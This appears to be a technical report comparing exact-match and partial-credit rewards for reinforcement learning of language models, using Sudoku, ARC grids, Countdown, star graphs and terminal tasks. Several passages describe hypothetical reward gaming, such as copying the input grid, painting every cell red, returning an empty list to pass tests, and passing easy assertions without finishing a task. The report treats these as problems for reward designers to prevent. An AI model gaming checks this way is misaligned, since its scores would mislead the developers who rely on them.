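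The 2025 theory also shows that a model can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward than from a less accurate one whose scores differ more across the model's likely answers. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found cases where training on a learned proxy beat training on the true reward. The best reward also depends on the model being trained, since a reward that barely varies across one model's likely answers can vary widely across another's. Exact match is an extreme case because a model that never finds the solution gets the same score on every attempt, even if the check is perfectly accurate.

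### What PPO and a KL penalty can change

PPO compares each attempt with a value network's prediction instead of the group average, so advantages can be non-zero even when every attempt in a group fails. If the network predicts a reward of 0.2 and every attempt earns 0, each has an advantage of about −0.2, and the update makes all of them less likely. But it doesn't show which other answers would be correct. Once the network learns to predict zero, these advantages disappear too.

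A value network can be more useful when the policy succeeds occasionally. Its prediction may rise partway through a promising attempt, which lets PPO give different credit to different tokens. But the network needs examples of success to learn what a promising attempt looks like. Razin and colleagues extended their 2023 proof to PPO, in its usual form and with a KL penalty.

When every attempt fails, only the KL penalty contributes to GRPO's update. The penalty can prevent a collapse, but it usually pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which could not solve the puzzle either, so it cannot teach the policy the solution.

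### Success rates in practice

A blog post, *GRPO, SFT, and teaching reasoning through arithmetic*, shows how much success rates vary within one small model. The task is Countdown, in which the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 67, 69 and 69 make 71 as 69 + 69 − 67. GRPO training ran on Qwen2.5-3B for 300 iterations in groups of four, with one point for correct formatting and one for a correct equation. The table shows results on 300 test problems, half of which require multiplication or division.

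| Problem type | Pass@1 before | Pass@10 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract, 3 numbers | 12.9% | 73.4% | 80.2% | 98.9% |
| Add or subtract, 4 numbers | 3.4% | 21.4% | 44.1% | 85.7% |
| Multiply or divide, 3 numbers | 1.5% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Multiply or divide, 4 numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model was the same size in every row, so size cannot explain the differences. Counting only rewards for correctness, the formula gives at most 42% mixed groups of four in the first row, 13% in the second, 6% in the third and none in the last. The post concludes that the model learned nothing about multiplication because nearly every group failed.

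That explains why multiplication didn't improve, but not why it got worse. On the problems that need multiplication, 22% of the original model's attempts used multiplication or division, and by iteration 200 none did. Success with addition and subtraction probably taught the policy to use those operations everywhere. Success on problems with three numbers could also carry over to problems with four, which may be why a starting rate of 3.4% was enough for addition while 1.5% was too low for multiplication.

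A second run in the same post casts more doubt on the idea that results depend only on the starting success rate. Supervised training on worked solutions raised pass@1 on three-number multiplication problems to 23.8%, enough for about two thirds of groups to contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO then brought pass@1 back to zero. According to the post, the cause was faulty arithmetic in the model's worked steps. Many of the correct answers were also to trivial problems that involved multiplying by 1. Each set-up ran only once, so the cause remains uncertain.

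Few papers report how many groups are wasted. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to rewrite search queries, rewarding it if the search then returned a relevant passage near the top. Every attempt scored zero in 18.34% of groups of eight, and only 6.5% of groups had any spread in their rewards. If both figures describe the same groups, the attempts all succeeded in the other 75%, so easy prompts wasted far more of the training than hard ones did. Solving puzzles is a very different task, and hard prompts may waste more of the training there.

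People often cite the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* as evidence that reinforcement learning requires a minimum model size. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves and failed to make use of the extra reasoning. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek recommends starting with a large enough model.

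In a counterexample from the same supplement, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. The model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Other teams have scored higher with models of this size. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists AIME 2024 scores of 56.4% for a model trained from Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base and 43.3% for one trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

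All of these successful small models had already trained on plenty of mathematics. This suggests that the outcome depends directly on how often the starting model succeeds on the training tasks, and that size is one of several things that raise this rate. The comparison is loose because the training recipes differed too, and the repetition in DeepSeek's failed runs may have had a separate cause.

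### Rare solutions in mixed groups

A mixed group gives a signal, but that signal may not reinforce the solutions that most need it. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, nearly always by one method, and finds a different correct method in 2% of attempts. If all the correct attempts in a group use the common method, the update strengthens that method. Because probabilities must add up to one, the rare method may become rarer.

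Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. Let $\mu$ be the total chance of a correct attempt and $\tau$ the chance of a rare kind of correct attempt. A group of size $G$ has mixed rewards but contains none of the rare kind with probability

$$(1-\tau)^G-(\mu-\tau)^G-(1-\mu)^G$$

The first term is the chance of missing the rare method. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt is correct or every attempt is wrong. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.02$, the result is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. Small groups often produce no update, and very large groups usually include the rare method. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes, which are the ones most developers can afford.

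A simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, showed the same pattern. Training raised the total probability of a correct answer at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it concentrated that probability on a small fraction of the correct answers.

Plyusov and colleagues propose giving less weight to groups in which most attempts are correct. They multiply every advantage in a group by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct attempts and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\gamma=1$, a group with seven correct attempts out of eight keeps one eighth of its weight, and a group with one correct attempt keeps seven eighths. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, the adjustment raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. Two variants of GRPO gained 3.2 and 3.6 points.

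The method costs no extra attempts, but it can only rescale a signal that exists, so it cannot help a group with no successes.

### Can an exact reward teach something new?

If a policy learns only from solutions it samples, reinforcement learning might just make its existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If training gives a model new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts.

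They found the opposite in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at small values of k, but the original models overtook them as k rose. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

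With so many attempts, an original model might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, which each model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On two AIME problems, the original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so training had apparently not produced a new way of reasoning.

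Changing the algorithm did little to help. Across six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the original model's pass@256 stayed between 42.6 and 43.9 points. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions, however, raised its pass@k above the original's at every k tested.

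These results fit the calculation for mixed groups. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. During training, a group of 16 attempts would contain a success only 1.6% of the time. A problem can therefore count as solvable in a pass@k test even though the model almost never earns a reward for it in training.

Cheng and colleagues looked at the same question with models trained on all six of GURU's domains. As in the earlier work, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one on AIME 2024, in this case at k = 64. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original at every k tested. On zebra puzzles, both trained models stayed ahead, though the smaller one levelled off near k = 32 while the larger one kept improving. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary pre-training data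 includes few such puzzles, which leaves more for models to learn through reinforcement learning.

The zebra result is the best evidence here that an exact reward can extend what a small model does within a realistic number of attempts. But the training reward required every element to be right, while the GURU benchmark scores zebra puzzles by the share of elements that are correct. If the pass@k comparison uses the benchmark's score, it doesn't show how many more puzzles the model can solve completely.

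Some of the gain may also come from better formatting. Three other 7-billion-parameter models trained from the same original model, mostly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less on the puzzles, compared with 39.4% for the GURU model. Random guesses in a valid layout would normally score higher than 1% through partial credit. The other models may therefore have failed to produce answers the program could read, as may the original model.

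The length of training and the way the model samples its answers affect the comparison too. As Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model, its pass@k at the largest k fell sharply for about 160 steps and then slowly rose. Sampling more randomly also improved results at large k, but when Yue and colleagues tried this, it did not close the gap in their models. Cheng and colleagues also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which a model, after prolonged training, found strategies that the original model did not reach even with extensive sampling, especially in areas where the original had struggled.

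The dispute is partly about what counts as a new skill. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. Training, however, depends on successes occurring often enough to reinforce. The evidence shows that an exact reward can make an occasional success frequent, and the zebra puzzle results suggest that this can carry over to puzzles the original model rarely solved. None of these experiments shows an exact reward teaching a skill when every attempt at every related task fails, and there is no reason to expect this from the policy gradient.

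### Failures with other causes

Small models can also fail to improve even when they often succeed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several reinforcement-learning recipes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on R1's solutions. Most gave no meaningful improvement. One had been reported to raise mathematics scores by 10 to 15%, but the retest found no statistically significant change. Only DeepscaleR improved results reliably across the tests. The starting model already solved 28.9% of AIME 2024 problems, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, so a complete lack of successes cannot explain these failures.

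Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in more detail in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents based on Qwen3-VL to do simple tasks on web pages, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. After supervised training, the smaller agent already completed 49.1% of 55 test episodes when it always chose its most likely action.

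None of the 18 GRPO runs produced a clear improvement. The best gained 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 10.9. Even on tasks of medium difficulty, where successes and failures should both have been common, the best run rose only from 37.1% to 42.9%, within the margin of error. Using larger groups, more training seeds or the 8-billion-parameter model did not change the conclusion.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect. At $3\times10^{-6}$ the agent barely changed. At $1\times10^{-5}$ its success rate fell to 33.3%, and at $2\times10^{-5}$ it fell to zero because the agent no longer produced valid actions. Adding a KL penalty at the highest rate prevented the collapse, but the agent then did exactly as well as before training.

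The same recipe worked on other tasks. Gan and colleagues picked ten on which the agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most likely one. On these, the best run raised success from 20% to 42% (the interval for the gain was 8 to 40 points). On the original tasks, sampling did worse than taking the most likely action, succeeding 32 to 38% of the time. Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO helps when sampling already finds better behaviour than the agent's default choice.

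The explanation is plausible, but the tests were small, and the ten tasks were chosen because they had this kind of room to improve. Still, the result is a reason not to blame every failed run on sparse rewards. On the middling tasks the agent probably had plenty of mixed groups, so a reward that also distinguished between failures might not have helped.

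## The case for partial credit, such as the share of grid cells filled correctly

Even when a policy never solves a task, some of its attempts are closer to correct than others, and a fixed rule can often measure the difference. Suppose four attempts at the 4 by 4 Sudoku fill 3, 5, 5 and 7 of the eight blanks correctly. Exact match gives all four a 0, so GRPO makes no update. Cell accuracy gives them 0.375, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.875. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.177, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the best attempt more likely and the worst one less likely.

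Partial credit keeps the main advantages of a rule, because a program still compares the answer with a known solution. If the solution is unique, a wrong grid always scores lower than the correct one. Unlike a format bonus, which a policy can earn with a single digit, partial credit rises only when more of the answer is right.

### How much signal partial credit adds

Suppose the policy fills each of the eight blanks correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. In groups of four attempts, exact match gives no signal about 93% of the time, because all four fail. Cell accuracy gives no signal only when all four have the same number of correct blanks, which happens about 1% of the time.

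The two rewards also differ in how much they encourage progress on a single blank. If $q_i$ is the chance that blank $i$ is right and there are $n$ blanks, the average exact-match reward is the product of all the $q_i$, and the average cell accuracy is their mean. Raising $q_i$ slightly changes these averages at the rates

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q_i}\prod_j q_j=\prod_{j\neq i}q_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial q_i}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_j q_j=\frac{1}{n}$$

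Under exact match, getting one blank right earns reward only if all the others are right too. Suppose a model fills each of eight blanks correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. A small gain in accuracy on one blank then raises the expected reward by 0.028 times that gain under exact match, and by 0.125 times under cell accuracy, the share of blanks filled correctly. With 100 blanks, the multipliers are about $10^{-22}$ and 0.01.

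The order reverses as the policy improves. With eight blanks, exact match gives the larger rate once the policy fills each blank correctly more than about 74% of the time, which corresponds to solving about 9% of whole puzzles. These figures don't account for GRPO's scaling, but they suggest that partial credit is most useful early in training, while exact match puts more weight on removing the last few errors.

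### What GRPO does to a small lead

As with the format bonus on ARC grids, dividing by the group's spread can hide how small a lead is. Suppose one attempt in a group of four scores $d$ more than the other three, which tie. Its reward is $\tfrac{3}{4}d$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}d$. Its advantage is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac{3}{4}d}{\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{4}d}=\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$$

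The lead $d$ cancels, so an attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 whether it is ahead by one blank out of eight, ahead by one cell out of 900, or the only complete solution under exact match.

This scaling helps a weak policy because even slight progress produces a full-sized update, but so does a lucky guess in one cell. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this scaling, a larger lead in reward produces a larger advantage. The advantage is 0.75 for the only correct solution under exact match, 0.094 for a response that leads by one blank in eight, and 0.0008 for one that leads by one cell in 900.

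Partial credit also affects training after the policy starts to succeed. Suppose four attempts have 5, 5, 7 and 8 correct blanks. The table shows their advantages under three rewards.

| Correct blanks | Exact match | Cell accuracy | Cell accuracy plus 1 for a full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.58 | −0.96 | −0.71 |
| 5 | −0.58 | −0.96 | −0.71 |
| 7 | −0.58 | 0.58 | −0.27 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.70 |

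If the reward is cell accuracy alone, the update makes the wrong grid with seven correct blanks more likely, even though the group contains a complete solution. A bonus for solving the whole puzzle corrects this. In this group, any bonus above 0.375 gives the grid with seven correct blanks a negative advantage. When no attempt solves the puzzle, ranking by the number of correct blanks still provides a signal.

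### Which cells to count

A developer has to decide whether to count all 16 cells or only the blanks. If every attempt copies the eight clues correctly, the score over all cells is $0.5+0.5r$, where $r$ is the score over the blanks. GRPO's normalization removes both the constant and the factor, so the advantages are the same either way. But counting the clues inflates reported accuracy, and the choice still matters for algorithms that don't rescale the reward.

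Attempts that alter the clues are harder to handle. A score over the blanks alone doesn't count these changes, so a policy isn't penalized for replacing a clue that conflicts with its answer. The strictest fix gives 0 to any grid with an altered clue, but a small model that often miscopies clues would then face a sparse reward again. A milder fix counts each altered clue as one wrong cell.

Grids of the wrong size cause similar trouble. If a policy writes the correct Sudoku solution as a string of 16 digits but leaves out the first, every later digit moves up one place, and for the puzzle used here none of them matches the solution. Comparing the grid row by row would limit the damage to the first row. Dividing the number of correct cells by the number of cells in the solution, rather than the number submitted, prevents a policy from scoring 1 by submitting a single cell it is sure of.

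Cell accuracy can mislead when a task has several correct answers. A valid solution loses credit for every cell that differs from the reference, and GRPO may rank it below a wrong grid that resembles the reference more closely.

### The copying trap

An ARC task might require turning ten cells of a 10 by 10 grid red and leaving the rest unchanged. A policy that copies the input scores 0.9 without solving anything. If the policy instead tries a wrong rule and recolours eight cells that should stay the same, it scores 0.82. In a group of three copies and one wrong guess, the copies get an advantage of 0.58 and the guess gets −1.73. Training therefore discourages changing the grid, and once every attempt is a copy, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

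Under GRPO, rescaling the scores so that a copy of the input earns 0 and a full solution earns 1 doesn't change the advantages. A useful correction has to change how the attempts in a group rank, but this one subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number, because every attempt in the group has the same input.

One option is to score only the cells that should change, but if those cells should all turn red, a policy can exploit this by painting the whole grid red. Another is to multiply the share of those cells that are filled correctly by the share of the other cells that are left unchanged.

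| Attempt | All cells | Only cells that should change | Product of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Recolours eight wrong cells | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Paints the whole grid red | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds six of the ten cells | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Solves the task | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product removes the reward for both copying and painting. It still gives no signal when every attempt misses all the cells that should change, so a policy that only copies would need to change at least one of them correctly by chance. Removing easy ways to earn the reward therefore makes it sparser again. A Sudoku scored on its blanks avoids this problem, although random digits from 1 to 4 would still fill about a quarter of the blanks correctly.

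### Partial credit in an early ARC environment

In *ARCLE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a training environment in which an agent edits an ARC grid one action at a time. The built-in reward requires an exact match. They expected agents to struggle with that reward, so in their experiments they penalized the agent after each action by the share of pixels that were wrong.

The editable grid starts as a copy of the input, but the penalty for wrong pixels applies after every action, which discourages the agent from leaving the copy unchanged. An agent that leaves 10% of the pixels wrong loses 0.1 after each action, whereas a single final score would penalize it only once.

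The experiments were much easier than ARC itself because the agent could see the answer and only had to reproduce it by colouring rectangles on grids of at most 5 by 5. Even so, ordinary PPO learned nothing when the starting grids and answers were random. Lee and colleagues then also trained the network to predict the previous reward, the current reward and the next state. With all three additions, three of four agents succeeded more than 95% of the time.

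Partial credit was therefore not enough by itself. It may still have made the additions more useful, because a reward that is nearly always zero gives a network little to predict. Lee and colleagues assumed that the pixel penalty was better than the exact reward without comparing them.

### Rewarding each new best grid

Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues (2025) later made the comparison on logic puzzles in *Beyond Interpolation*. They trained graph neural networks, which represent a puzzle's cells as connected points, on six puzzles from a popular collection, including Tents, in which the player places tents beside trees. At each step the network chose an action for every cell at once, and it could revise the grid repeatedly. PPO trained the network using the rewards it received along the way.

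The first trials used a reward only for solving the puzzle, and the agents learned slowly and performed poorly. The researchers replaced it with a reward for beating the best grid so far. If $Q_t$ is the number of correct cells at step $t$, the reward for the next step is

$$r_t=\max\!\Big(0,\;Q_{t+1}-\max_{t'\le t}Q_{t'}\Big)$$

Suppose the number of correct cells goes from 3 to 5, falls to 4 and then rises to 6. The rewards are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 3, the difference between the best grid and the first. The agent isn't penalized for leaving a promising but mistaken arrangement, and it can't be rewarded twice for the same progress by undoing a move and repeating it.

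A second version also left out correct cells that were part of a visible rule violation. The sample Sudoku attempt from the start of this report has five correctly filled blanks, but its count would be four because the correct 4 in the bottom-left corner clashes with a wrong 4 higher up the same column.

With one of these denser rewards, the networks solved at least 99% of test puzzles the same size as those used in training in four games, 84% in Unruly and 69% in Loopy. The two versions performed about equally well at that size, but the version that accounted for violations did slightly better on puzzles four and nine times as large. When Grillo and colleagues tested the solved-or-not reward again, the networks learned no reasonable policy.

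These networks had no pre-training, so at first they had little chance of solving a puzzle. A language model may start with a success rate high enough to learn from. The networks also got feedback after each change to the grid, whereas a language model trained with GRPO usually gets one score for the finished answer. The result is good evidence that partial credit can overcome a nearly complete lack of successes, but weaker evidence about how much a language model would gain.

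### Sudoku rewards in diffusion language models

Several researchers have rewarded diffusion language models for the share of blank Sudoku cells they fill correctly. These models start with an answer full of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. In *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies*, Hong, An and colleagues (2025) froze the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA and trained a small network to choose which blank it should fill next. The answer already contained the clues, so the model couldn't alter them.

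The order in which positions are filled matters because an early mistake limits the remaining choices. A common rule is to fill the position where the model is most confident, which gave LLaDA an accuracy of 70.5% on 4 by 4 Sudoku. Training the small network with GRPO in groups of six raised this to 81.7%. The same kind of reward gave a much smaller gain on zebra puzzles, from 33.7% to 36.2%.

Hong and colleagues also tried an exact-match reward on Sudoku, with which the model learned more slowly and reached 80.1%. Exact match evidently wasn't too sparse here, since it still gave most of the improvement. The experiment trained only the order in which cells were filled, so it is little evidence of whether partial credit helps a model learn to choose the right digits.

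Mathematics answers have no cells to count, so Hong and colleagues added a different graded score to the right-or-wrong reward. For example, the attempt in each group that the frozen model rated most probable earned an extra 0.25, and the least probable earned nothing extra. This score ranks attempts even when all of them fail, but it measures the model's confidence rather than how much of the answer is right. They justified it by observing that more probable attempts were more often correct.

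*Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* trained LLaDA itself, using the Sudoku reward from an earlier method called d1. Sudoku accuracy rose from 11.7% to 94.3%. d1 had reached only 22.1% with essentially the same reward, so partial credit cannot explain most of the gain. If these figures are the share of blanks filled correctly rather than the share of whole grids solved, random digits would score about 25%. In that case, the starting model must often have failed to produce a readable grid, and some of the improvement would come from learning the format.

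The newer method also uses partial credit to judge the steps within an attempt. At each step, a diffusion model makes a provisional prediction for every remaining blank, and a program can score that grid as if it were finished. If the provisional grid has four of eight blanks right and the final one has six, the later steps improved the score by 0.25. Under exact match, both grids would usually score 0. Adding this comparison between provisional and final grids raised accuracy from 93.6% to 94.3% on Sudoku and from 82.4% to 85.2% on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. The experiments did not compare cell accuracy with exact match.

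Dividing credit among the parts of an attempt is different from giving partial credit for its answer. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) split a diffusion model's output into blocks and trained a network to estimate how much each block contributed to the final reward. These estimates multiply the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage. On 4 by 4 Sudoku, adding the network to a method that explores and prunes alternative continuations raised the peak training reward from 0.36 to 0.85. But when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, and multiplying them has no effect. Partial credit can help in that case by giving the attempts different rewards.

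### Software tests and terminal tasks

For programs, a developer can likewise reward the share of tests passed. A function that passes six of ten tests scores 0.6 under partial credit and 0 under GURU's stricter rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* used this share to score coding correctness and gave no reward to programs that imported certain restricted modules. It did not compare this reward with a pass-or-fail one.

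Partial credit for passing tests can create a problem similar to the copying trap. Suppose a function should list the duplicate entries in a table, but the tables in seven of its ten tests have no duplicates. A program that always returns an empty list scores 0.7 without looking for duplicates. Before training, a developer can run trivial programs against the tests to find the ones they pass, then remove those tests or give them less weight.

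Partial credit matters most when each attempt takes a lot of computing. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter agent that types commands in a Linux terminal. One task can take more than 300 turns, and a single batch of attempts uses hundreds of hours of computing in isolated environments. When an attempt ends, a program checks a list of separate conditions, called assertions. The reward is the number of assertions that pass, on a scale that stays fixed throughout training.

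Yang and colleagues argue that a pass-or-fail result gives too little information for the work needed to get it. Such a result provides at most one bit per attempt, and only about 0.08 bits if 1% of attempts succeed. A count of how many of 16 assertions pass can take 17 values and so carry up to 4.1 bits, though some of the differences between counts may have little to do with solving the task.

The researchers reward the total number of assertions passed rather than the share, which gives more weight to tasks with many assertions. Passing 10 of 40 assertions earns more than passing all 4 of 4. They wanted harder tasks to contribute more, and they wanted the reward to mean the same thing from one training step to the next. That consistency matters for PPO, whose value network predicts rewards across all tasks. The choice would make no difference in a GRPO group, because every attempt is tested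 against the same list and scaling the rewards within the group cancels the effect of the number of assertions.

This is an outcome reward because the program checks only the finished result, although Yang and colleagues call it a process reward. The value network therefore has to identify which of the many earlier actions contributed to the reward.

After reinforcement learning, the agent resolved 64.0% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% after supervised training, or about 13 more tasks. That gain reflects the whole training method, because the developers also selected 15,000 tasks for quality, gave the value network a head start, and corrected mismatches between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them.

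An earlier campaign with a binary reward never beat the supervised model, which supports the argument for partial credit. But one of the project's task collections recorded only pass or fail for each task, so the campaigns may have differed in tasks as well as rewards.

A policy could also earn credit by passing easy assertions without finishing the task. To limit this, Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose checks were too weak to confirm the goal and watched for unusual growth in the length of attempts. They also tried two variants of reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, and both failed.

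### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recall a system that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It earned a reward for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. They proved that one form of shaping avoids such problems in every task. A developer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

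$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards unless it is 1. Any other form of extra reward changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

Suppose the potential is the number of correct cells and there is no discounting. In the earlier example, the potential goes from 3 to 5 to 4 to 6, so the extra rewards are 2, −1 and 2. Losing a correct cell now subtracts as much reward as gaining one adds. In a task that ends, the potential must also return to zero after the last step, which adds a final reward of −6. The total is −3, the negative of the starting potential. Every other route from the same start has the same total, so shaping cannot make one route better than another.

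A final cell-accuracy score does not meet this condition. It leaves out the last subtraction, so attempts that end with more correct cells keep a larger reward. Grillo and colleagues' reward for a new best grid does not meet it either, since its total depends on the best grid the agent reaches.

When no available policy solves every puzzle, rewarding cell accuracy can favour a different policy from rewarding only complete solutions. Suppose one policy solves 30% of Sudokus and fills half the blanks correctly in the rest, while another always gets seven of eight blanks right. Their average cell accuracies are 0.65 and 0.875, so cell accuracy favours the policy that never solves a puzzle. A policy that solved every puzzle would be best under both rewards, but a small model may never learn to do that. Adding a large enough bonus for complete solutions would put the first policy ahead. In this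 example the bonus has to exceed 0.75, because the first policy trails by 0.225 and earns the bonus only 30% of the time.

Shaping that meets the condition would not help GRPO when the algorithm gives each attempt a single total score, because the extra rewards add the same amount to every attempt at a puzzle and subtracting the group average removes it. PPO can use the rewards step by step, so shaping may speed up learning while the value network is still inaccurate. Final cell accuracy breaks the condition by giving failed attempts with more correct cells a higher total. This lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails, but it can also favour a policy that never finishes a puzzle.

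## The case for keeping the exact reward and changing the tasks or the starting model

An exact reward gives credit only for solving the task, so a policy can't raise its score by improving attempts that still fail. Researchers who want to keep this reward see the sparse-reward problem as a policy succeeding too rarely. They give the policy easier tasks, more attempts, part of the solution or better initial training, and leave the reward at 1 or 0.

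Making a task modestly easier can greatly raise the success rate. The policy in the earlier Sudoku example, which solves 1.7% of puzzles with eight blanks, would solve 21.6% of puzzles with three. The share of groups of 16 with both successes and failures would rise from 24% to 98%. Training on the easier puzzles helps only if what the policy learns from three blanks carries over to eight.

### A search task with no successes

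Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that a small model never solved at first. A star graph has a centre and several branches that run outwards without meeting. The prompt lists the graph's edges in a jumbled order and asks for the path from the centre to the end of one branch. Their sample prompt contains this graph:

```
Edges    81,252   97,124   285,182   97,285   97,81   124,199
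From     97
To       252
Answer   97,81,252
```

This graph has three branches (degree 3) and three nodes on each path (path length 3). The reward is 1 if the submitted path matches the true one and 0 otherwise. A model that starts down the wrong branch has to detect the error, go back and try another branch.

The hard version had degree 10 and path length 10. Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on it with four methods:

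- Dr. GRPO, with five attempts per graph.
- VinePPO, which gives each reasoning step its own advantage.
- Progress rewards, which add step scores based on a second policy's attempts, called the prover's.
- Best-of-N training, which aims for at least one correct answer in N attempts and so should encourage variety.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero, even though the two that score steps trained for about five times as long as the others. All four worked on graphs of degree 3 and path length 3, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures. But Best-of-N training was a weak method to compare against, since it also failed on graphs of degree 5 and path length 5, which Dr. GRPO could solve, and its responses sometimes degenerated into repeated characters.

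### Why the step rewards were not dense

VinePPO scores a step by how much it improves the chance of success:

$$\hat A_{\text{step}} = V(\text{after the step}) - V(\text{before the step})$$

Here $V$ is the share of attempts that succeed when the policy continues from that point. Prakash and Buvanesh used three attempts for each estimate. If one of three succeeds before a step and two of three succeed after it, the step's reward is 1/3. If every attempt fails, the reward is 0 − 0 = 0, even if the step was sensible. Progress rewards have the same weakness when the prover always fails.

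Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried stronger provers. One had trained on graphs of degree 5 and path length 5 and solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The other had trained on a mixture of those graphs and hard ones and solved about 85%. The step scores were now non-zero about 50% of the time with the first prover and 60% with the second, so the reward varied, but the policy still failed to learn the task and its responses often became repetitive. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the policy, which might be unable to continue from a point where a prover succeeds.

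A program computes cell accuracy from the known answer, so it doesn't depend on successful attempts. The experiment didn't include this kind of reward, so it doesn't refute partial credit. The closest equivalent would be the share of nodes in the right position. It would rank a path that leaves the correct branch late above one that leaves it early, but paths that start down a wrong branch would all score about the same.

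### Which easier graphs helped

When graphs of degree 5 and path length 5 made up half the training data, the policy learned to solve the hard graphs too, with the same exact reward and Dr. GRPO. The two stronger provers came from this kind of training. The one that never trained on hard graphs still had a 65% success rate, which shows how much carried over from the easier graphs.

Other easy graphs did not help:

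| Easier graphs in the mixture | Behaviour on the graphs | Hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 5, path length 5 | Searches successfully | Learned |
| Degree 2, path length 5 | Often explores two branches, then answers | Not learned |
| Degree 5, path length 2 | Looks up the answer in the edge list, with no backtracking | Not learned |
| All three kinds | Solves every kind in the mixture | Learned |

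In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the policy solved the easy half and none of the hard half.

An easy task is useful only if the policy sometimes solves it and solving it requires the same procedure as the hard task. When the path length is 2, the destination is next to the centre, so the policy never has to follow a branch or turn back. With only two branches, it never has to keep searching after two failures. A Sudoku with one blank would probably be a poor training task too, because the solver only has to spot the missing digit in a row. A puzzle in which filling one blank makes the next one solvable is closer to the full task.

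Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every easier version of the task available, because it is hard to know in advance which ones will transfer. Their evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, and they leave open whether the advice holds for mathematics or programming.

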